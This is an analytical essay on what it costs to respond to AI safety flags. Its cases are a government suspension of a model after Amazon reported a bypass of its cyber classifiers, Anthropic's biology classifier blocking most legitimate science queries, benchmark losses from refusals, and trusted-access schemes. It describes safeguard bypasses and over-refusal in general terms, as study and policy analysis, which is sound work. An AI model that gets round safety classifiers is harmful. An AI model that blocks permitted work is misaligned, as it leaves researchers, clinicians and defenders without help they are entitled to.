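These other motives make it harder to say how much Amazon's report contributed to the suspension. The billing studies had a similar problem, because some patients who had a heart scan after a routine ECG would have had one anyway. If the NSA already wanted controls, the report may have brought forward a step that would have come in some form without it.

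### Whether it was a false alarm

Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the one piece of exploit code could produce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This comparison serves the same purpose as the unscreened group in a medical trial. The relevant measure is how much more an attacker could do with the bypass than without it, which was close to zero according to Anthropic's figures.

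The company's second argument depends on its classifiers, which it deliberately sets to block some requests that are probably harmless as well as the dangerous ones. It calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin. The mildest bypasses let through only requests within this margin, which are unlikely to do damage. A more serious bypass unlocks a specific harmful ability, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June was of the mildest kind and that nobody had found a universal one.

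If Anthropic is right, the case resembles overdiagnosis more than a false positive. The bypass was real, and the company later trained a classifier to block it, but it would have added nothing to what attackers already had. The case was a false positive only if the government claimed that Fable 5 gave the public the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

Kahn points out that attackers could use Amazon's method to find weaknesses, and it isn't harmless just because older models can do the same. Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its first public response, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws, while the later post acknowledged the exploit code.

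The more serious worry is that one gap in the safeguards could be a sign of others. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, and that someone would probably find a universal bypass eventually. An official who had a day to decide, and who believed the company wasn't taking the problem seriously, could reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts looked for more gaps. That would justify a short pause, but it is a weaker argument for an 18-day suspension, or for cutting off the approved organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence.

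The main independent assessment of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report, and in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She called the order misguided. In her view, the researchers had made the kind of request that people who defend computer systems make every day, and any attempt to block it would only make the model worse for them. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic did not pay her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. However, Anthropic chose her, and she assessed the report without repeating the tests.

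About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, including Chinese ones, could already review code similarly. SANS Institute, which trains security staff, thought the restrictions probably hurt defenders more than attackers, who had long ago combined several models into capable systems. These are informed opinions on what other models can do, but they are weaker evidence about the bypass itself, since Moussouris noted that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

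The evidence that the alarm was false therefore comes largely from tests by Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. In its favour, Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. It also says that CAISI, the body Kessler pointed to, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But that is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have a gap that matters. The government has not published an evaluation that would settle the question.

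### The classifier that came afterwards

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to Opus 4.8, a step known as a fallback.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos. She also thinks other American developers are under pressure to make their safeguards too sensitive to avoid similar orders.

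If Anthropic's tests were right, this part of the follow-up had little benefit against attackers, who could get the same help from other models. It did help end the suspension. That probably made it worthwhile for users who wanted Fable 5 back, but not for programmers whose work it interrupts.

In response to the episode, Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. Its criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A scale agreed beforehand might have prevented some of the argument in June. But Anthropic proposed this one after the dispute, and Amazon's bypass looks least serious on the first criterion. The government could reasonably give more weight to the others.

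*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners because of its advanced abilities. OpenAI said that this should not become the usual practice.

### Why Anthropic blocked biology

Anthropic's evaluations led to the biology block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon by providing abilities unavailable elsewhere. For cyberattacks, the company argued the opposite about the bypass of Fable 5.

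Harmless and dangerous biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present a dangerous project as ordinary research.

Anthropic classes biology requests as clearly harmless, very probably harmless, dual-use (usable for good or harm), or clearly harmful. A precise classifier would block only the last two groups. Anthropic did not have one at launch, so it set a safety margin wide enough to include almost all biology requests. It expected many false positives but preferred them to holding back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

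To illustrate that choice with invented numbers, suppose users send a million biology requests, and ten come from someone trying to make a weapon. A classifier that blocks all ten, along with 95% of the harmless requests, blocks about 95,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If Anthropic then cuts the harmless blocks by 85%, the ratio is still about 14,000 to one, so the positive predictive value remains tiny.

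A low value doesn't make the classifier a bad idea, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A false positive from the classifier usually means a somewhat weaker answer, whereas one in ovarian screening could lead to surgery. A missed attacker could contribute to a catastrophe.

In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older model, and the user sees a notice about the switch. At launch the older model was Opus 4.8, and for biology it is now Opus 5. Businesses that build Fable 5 into their own software get no answer to a blocked request unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, so a block can come from something the user never typed. The conversation stays with the older model until the user switches back, and the original request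 may then set off the classifier again.

### The August update

On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. A written set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, defines what the classifier should block. Anthropic rewrote these rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

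Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret a lab result, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical work. Anthropic still blocks a large share of dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. In the autumn, Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, though it planned to give vetted researchers wider access.

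The 85% is a relative reduction, and Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after. If the first classifier blocked almost every biology request, perhaps one in seven still falls back. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use requests, but it gave no numbers for this, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain in specificity came with a loss of sensitivity.

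The people who lost most may also have gained least. People with questions about blood tests got Fable 5 back in August, but toxicologists still get the older model, even though they are among those who could do the most good with a better one.

### What the blocks did to test scores

Independent testers measured some of the effects in June, before Anthropic took the model offline. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, which ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

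The gap of 37.6 points is roughly the share of questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the safeguards blocked more than a third of the questions. A model that scores 93.18% has less than 7 points left to gain, so using Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 on the blocked questions can't have lowered the score by more than that, and the large drop affected only users with no fallback.

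| Test | What the safeguards did | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Blocked more than a third of the questions | 93.18% with fallback, 55.56% without |
| Vals Index (overall score) | Blocked few questions | 75.14% with fallback, 74.92% without |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | Sent about 8% of tasks to Opus 4.8 | First place, including the fallback answers |
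| Agents' Last Exam (long practical tasks) | Blocked about 35% of tasks | 22.8% passed by Fable 5 alone, 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took over |

Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions, but its overall Vals score barely changed, so the harm fell mostly on a few subjects. The Agents' Last Exam figures are harder to interpret because the tasks that switched to Opus 4.8 may have been harder than the rest. Switching models halfway through a long task could also do more damage than switching on a single question.

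The steps that followed the flag also made it harder for outsiders to test the model and find out whether the flag was right. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' requests and answers for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning puzzles secret, declined to run its official tests under that rule. The less restricted Mythos 5 was not available to independent testers.

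The published scores apply to the safeguards at launch. Anthropic has since made the coding classifier stricter and the biology classifier looser, changing the balance between blocking misuse and blocking legitimate queries in both fields.

### Comparing the two responses

| | Suspension | Biology block |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US government | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and an unpublished government evaluation | Anthropic's own evaluations |
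| What users lost | Both models, for every purpose | Fable 5's answers on almost all biology |
| How quickly it took effect | Within about a day of Amazon's warning | From the launch |
| How it eased | The government lifted it after 18 days | Anthropic narrowed it after two months |
| What remains | A stricter classifier for coding | Blocks on much dual-use biology |

Anthropic's other models stayed available during the suspension, so it in effect sent every request to an older model for about 18 days. Users had Fable 5 for about 40 days between its launch and the August update. If 8% of their requests fell back to an older model during that time, as in the Artificial Analysis tests, the blocks were equivalent to about three days without Fable 5. By this rough comparison, users lost nearly six times as much use of the model to the suspension as to the blocks.

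The comparison is crude because the 8% includes blocks in other fields, ordinary users may ask less about science than the tests did, and a virologist who could hardly use Fable 5 lost far more than three days. It still suggests that, for the average user, a total response does more damage in a short time than a partial one does over weeks.

A partial response is also easier to correct. Anthropic could loosen the biology classifier one subject at a time and see how often it blocked requests. The government's order had no option between requiring a licence for every foreigner and requiring none, although officials did take one intermediate step by letting some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. An order to fix the bypass within a few days, with a shutdown only if Anthropic failed, would have given both sides time to check Amazon's findings.

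Switching a model off entirely does have the advantage of working even when nobody knows where the danger lies, whereas a classifier can block only what its designers have thought of. If Amazon had found a universal bypass, switching the model off would have been the safer choice. Speed also matters more for a model already in public use than for one not yet released.

The suspension shows that a single disputed finding can cause all of a model's users to lose access within about a day. The biology update shows that a developer can remove most blocks on harmless queries without withdrawing the model. Neither case shows how common such events are, and the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration makes the suspension a poor guide to what would happen to another company.

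It is also impossible to tell from this case what the restrictions prevented, which is hard to learn after any precautionary flag. If the biology block stopped even one serious attempt to make a weapon, that far outweighed the inconvenience. The suspension is easier to judge, because outsiders could rerun Anthropic's comparison with other models if they had Amazon's report.

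## Who pays for the steps after an AI flag, and when they are worth it

The harm from restricting an AI model extends beyond the people who can no longer use it. The developer may lose sales and part of its lead, and competitors may win its customers. The public may wait longer for a new drug, but it may also avoid a cyberattack. Much of the evidence on these effects comes from parties with a stake in the answer, above all Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

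### Developers

Before the sale, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, which tells investors about the company and its risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages list threats to the business. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it might suffer "material revenue losses" after President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using its models. It also wrote that government measures such as the June export controls could seriously damage its reputation, whatever the outcome.

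The February order came out of a dispute over military use, so a capability flag did not cause those losses. The warning about reputation is more relevant. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so most of the risk lies with its other customers. A business that built its software on Fable 5 learned in June that it could lose access to the model within hours, and it may now want a second supplier.

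Neither warning measures a loss. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk, so companies tend to list every risk. The threat of lawsuits also makes factual statements in a prospectus more trustworthy than those in a blog post. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for the training run Anthropic postponed in November. The writer still believes the start date had changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

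NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. A restriction that takes a flagged model offline is expensive partly because the company loses the income from that model but still has to pay those fixed costs, although it can use the spare computers for something else.

Anthropic's results don't show how much it lost. Using the prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months. He thinks that is weak for Anthropic and that it lost ground to OpenAI. One of his explanations is Fable 5's data retention, which came with the model's safeguards and so counts as a cost of the follow-up. He also suggests that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, that GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and perhaps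 that people use AI less in summer. The revenue figures can't separate these causes.

### The price of holding back Mythos

Amodei made the most specific claim about cost in October, when he defended Anthropic on X against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He listed nine decisions that he considered good for safety and bad for business, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *I take responsibility*. One was holding back Mythos. Anthropic had its first models of that class in February but did not release one to the general public until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

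Four months is long compared with the usual gap between the leading companies, so the claim is plausible. But Amodei was answering an accusation that Anthropic puts growth first, which gave him a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. He also measured the sacrifice in months of lead, not dollars.

The delay may have had other causes. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger was meant to hide a shortage of computers to serve the public. If Anthropic could not have served everyone in February, the safety decision caused less than four months of the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Four months is therefore best read as an upper limit, like the 27 days for Astra.

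Developers also get a recruiting benefit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once recruits told them so. Semafor reported in June that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its standing with the engineers it wants to hire. Investors didn't seem to mind the November delay either, though the evidence is weak. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day.

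### Users

Most of the burden of Fable 5's original safeguards fell on biologists, and some of them still bear it. Amodei wrote in October that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are and that rivals use this to win customers. He also wrote that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Both statements helped his case by making the safeguards look burdensome and necessary. The claim about rivals is easy to believe, because a company whose models refuse less has a good reason to advertise it. The claim about blocked attempts is harder to check, because a request that looked like weapons work may have come from a terrorist or a curious student, and Anthropic can't always know which.

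Security researchers complain that blocks hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can switch to another model, but a hospital's security team may be allowed to use only one or two products, so a block can delay the team for much longer.

With better identity checks, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans under the June order instead of cutting everyone off. The total harm would have been much smaller and would have fallen almost entirely on people abroad and foreign residents of the United States. More orders of this kind may come. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that the prospectus includes warnings about future US limits on serving customers linked to China, and about Chinese retaliation that would restrict access to American models.

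### Rivals and smaller firms

Competitors gain from a restriction if customers switch to them or if they use the time to catch up. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan piece that mocks Amodei's proposals, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was putting off its next training run. Google might well have released them anyway. Chinese developers have also been catching up. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic warned investors that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster. That warning is also an argument for weaker rules at home or tougher ones abroad.

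Companies that get early access to a restricted model also benefit. Anthropic first gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Starting with companies whose software or services reach so many people made sense, because one repair can protect all of those people. But these firms were already dominant, and for a few months they had a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy.

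Smaller developers worry more about the cost of outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits at four levels of rigour. The lowest level, roughly the best of current practice, would apply to any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the most advanced ones. Companies closest to the state of the art would need the next level, which gives auditors more confidence because they see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could expect more work if governments adopted it.

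Tying the level to a model's ability spares most start-ups, but a small company that builds a very capable model would still pay almost as much as a large one. If an audit cost $5 million, an invented figure, that would be about 0.01% of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million. Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about embedded evaluators and waiting periods. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that such rules let incumbents shut out newcomers. But Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a video start-up would probably pay nothing. The danger is greater for a future rival to Anthropic, which may fail before customers hear of it.

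An auditor paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient if it hopes for another contract. Brundage and colleagues want new payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

### The public

Withholding a dangerous model protects people who will never know they were protected. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that releasing Mythos to any paying customer would have exposed previously unknown flaws in nearly all software to attackers. He says he is taking Anthropic's word for this because the company had publicly shown many of the flaws and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, which would soon have noticed a bluff.

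If he is right, Anthropic's partners had from April until at least June to repair software before anyone else had such a model, and perhaps until the autumn, when GLM-5.3 came close. The benefit depends on how many flaws they repaired in that time, which they know better than the public does.

The public also loses when a useful model arrives late or answers badly. A toxicologist who gets weaker help may take longer to find an antidote, and a small charity may have to leave a flaw in its website. These losses are likely to go uncounted because they are spread thinly over many people, which is also why screening trials seldom count lost time. Disasters that didn't happen are just as hard to see, so it isn't obvious whether the omissions make follow-up look better or worse than it is.

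### Trusted access

Companies try to reduce these burdens without dropping the restrictions mainly through trusted access, which lifts some of the blocks for users the company has checked. Besides Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, Mowshowitz's *AI #164* mentions GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less capable OpenAI model with a similarly limited release, and GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offered to selected users in the life sciences.

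So far the companies have mostly chosen large or well-known organisations, especially security firms and makers of widely used software. The companies can quickly vet these organisations, which can do a lot of good with the model. A freelance researcher who finds flaws in her spare time may be just as skilled, but she has no employer to vouch for her.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a programme moves the burden. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless requests a day, and 600 of them come from people the company could check. Once it has checked them, only 400 harmless requests a day are blocked, so the classifier's positive predictive value rises although the classifier hasn't changed. The people who send the 600 have had to apply and wait. Nothing has improved for the people who send the other 400, because they can't qualify or don't want to hand over their documents.

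The check is also a test, with errors of its own. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's system. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors its checks on customers vary by sales channel. A false negative here is more serious than one from a classifier, because an impostor who passes gets the model with fewer restrictions than anyone else.

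### When a response is worth its cost

Whether to respond to a flag, and how strongly, depends on four numbers:

> Gain = p × r × L − K

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss if nobody responds to a real danger, r is the share of that loss the response would prevent, and K is the loss the response itself causes, including losses to users and the public as well as the developer's lost revenue. L and K have to be in the same unit. A response is worth making if the gain is positive, and the best response is the one with the largest gain.

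The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose L is 1,000. Withdrawing the model would prevent 90% of the loss and cost 80. A classifier would prevent 70% and cost 15.

| Chance that the danger is real | Gain from withdrawing the model | Gain from adding a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −62 | −1 |
| 5% | −35 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 55 |
| 40% | 280 | 265 |

At a 10% chance, both responses are better than doing nothing, but the classifier is much better than withdrawal. An official who compared withdrawal only with inaction would withdraw the model and give up most of the possible gain. At 5%, withdrawal does more harm than good. The classifier is worthwhile when the chance is above about 2%, and withdrawal is worthwhile when it is above about 9%. Withdrawal becomes better than the classifier at about 33%.

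The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If L is 10,000, withdrawal gains more than the classifier at a 5% chance (370 against 335). So two people who agree about the tests and the costs can still disagree about the response, because one is thinking of stolen credit cards and the other of a failed power grid.

The estimate of r should leave out harm that would happen anyway. Anthropic's defence in June was in effect a claim that r was close to zero, because other models could find the same flaws. If half of the attackers would switch to another model, r falls by half. This has the same effect as halving p, so withdrawal at a 10% chance now loses 35. Semafor thought this defence could weaken Anthropic's claim to the moral high ground, since a company known for its warnings was now playing down its own model. But the two positions are compatible, because the defence concerned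 what one bypass had exposed, while the warnings concerned the model without its safeguards.

The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p or L precisely. When L is very large, the formula can justify almost any response. If L were a million, withdrawal would be worthwhile even at a 1 in 11,000 chance of danger, which no evaluation can distinguish from zero. The answer then depends almost entirely on a guess, often made by the company that will pay for the response. The rule is more useful for comparing responses, since many people who disagree about L can still agree that a cheap response that prevents most of the harm should come first.

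It also helps explain why a short pause for testing can be better than any immediate response. Suppose that a pause of a few days costs 5, that nothing bad happens in the meantime, and that testing then shows for certain whether the danger is real. At a 10% chance of real danger, the developer pays 5 and withdraws the model only if the danger is real, for an average gain of 77, compared with 55 for going straight to the classifier. Real tests are less conclusive, so a pause could be worth at most 77 in this example.

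### Where the medical comparison breaks down

The same rule could apply to a biopsy, but the man with the high PSA was weighing his own possible losses, so his doctors could reasonably leave the choice to him.

The harm from a missed AI danger falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The victims would bear any losses the insurers and the company could not pay.

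This changes the developer's incentives. Suppose the developer would pay the full 15 for the classifier in the example but bear only a tenth of the loss from an attack. At a 10% chance of danger, the classifier gains 55 for society and loses 8 for the developer. The developer would come out ahead only if the chance were above 21%, compared with 2% for society. Users bear part of the cost of a classifier, which makes the company more willing to add it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty leaves the company much discretion, and most of the argument for outside rules rests on the gap between the developer's incentives and society's interests.

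The other large difference favours caution with AI. A developer can later release a model it has held back or loosen a classifier that blocks too much, but a surgeon can't put back a prostate. Some losses remain, such as customers who don't return or research that came too late for a patient. Still, a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken operation, and it gives people time to find the mistake. Releasing a model is also partly reversible, since the company can switch it off, but if someone has copied the weights, the harm from a miss may be more permanent than in medicine.

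Releasing a flagged model and watching closely how people use it is closer to active surveillance in medicine than holding the model back is. Under active surveillance, doctors postpone the harmful step, the operation, while the possible danger stays in the body. Holding back a model also involves waiting, but there the waiting is the response to the flag and keeps the possible danger away from the public.

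### Delay as the benefit

In medical screening, delay counts as a harm. But some people want AI development to go more slowly whether or not a particular model is dangerous, because safety research needs time. They would count the delay included in K as a benefit.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long various measures would delay two milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and favours a pause. The estimates are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check against events.

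| Wait before a new model helps to build better ones | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is so short because the company's other research continues in the meantime. If he is right, the postponement gave the world almost no extra time, though it may have improved Anthropic's security.

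Rivals complicate the case for delay in a way that has no parallel in a clinic. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a mathematical model of a race between two developers. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses and the other races to catch up, so the pause gives up the lead and may not delay dangerous AI by much. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Much of his disagreement with Amodei, who opposes a general pause, is about how soon researchers will know how to build potentially dangerous AI safely, and knowing the cost of a delay to one company doesn't help answer that question.

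### Do costly responses discourage flags?

The developer runs the tests, sets the threshold and pays for the response, so a costly response gives it a reason to avoid raising the flag. It could test less, set the threshold higher or interpret a borderline result in its own favor. It could also raise the flag but weaken the response.

Critics see signs of this at Anthropic. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, its policy gave broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but left out the promised detailed warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version of the policy was outdated and that a revision published in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

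The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Calvin criticized this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it broke promises people had relied on, and that the new policy is a plan and not a set of commitments. The policy still includes a risk report every three to six months, a public safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's independent trust can veto a big advance. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. By June, Anthropic said it would pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same.

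The episode fits the theory that cost weakens safety rules, since a company in a close race gave up its most expensive promise. But it is weak evidence that cost discourages flags, because the new policy loosened what Anthropic must do after finding a danger, which is a separate step from finding one. The company also later held Mythos back until June and postponed its next training run in November, which would be odd if it cared only about the expense. Dropping the pledge may even have made the company more honest about dangers, because admitting one no longer obliges it to stop, though that would also make a flag less useful.

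The precautionary flag on Claude Opus 4 is also ambiguous. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, saying the company wanted to "bias towards caution". That is the opposite of avoiding a flag, but Anthropic launched the model with the safeguards already in place, so the flag was only a small burden. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical is better evidence against the theory, because that flag stopped work inside the company. But it was a single case, in a month when OpenAI was under scrutiny for the Hugging Face break-in.

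TIME also reports Anthropic's answer to the critics, which is that the company has a financial reason to build safeguards early if a flag without them means a delayed release. Kaplan said that it was trying to be "proactively prepared". This works when the company can see the danger coming and knows how to guard against it, but less well when a model's abilities jump before the safeguards are ready, as Astra's did.

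A company may also raise flags too readily if responding to them costs little and they bring publicity, and the public may then learn to ignore the flags. Big Technology asks whether "most dangerous" has become a way of saying "most powerful".

Outside evaluators could weaken the link between finding a problem and paying for the response. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and they want rules that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Access alone isn't enough. According to Tech Trenches, the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Making the response proportionate to the finding would also help. In the worked example, a developer's incentive to look away is 80 if it expects every flag to end in withdrawal,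 but 15 if it expects to add a classifier.
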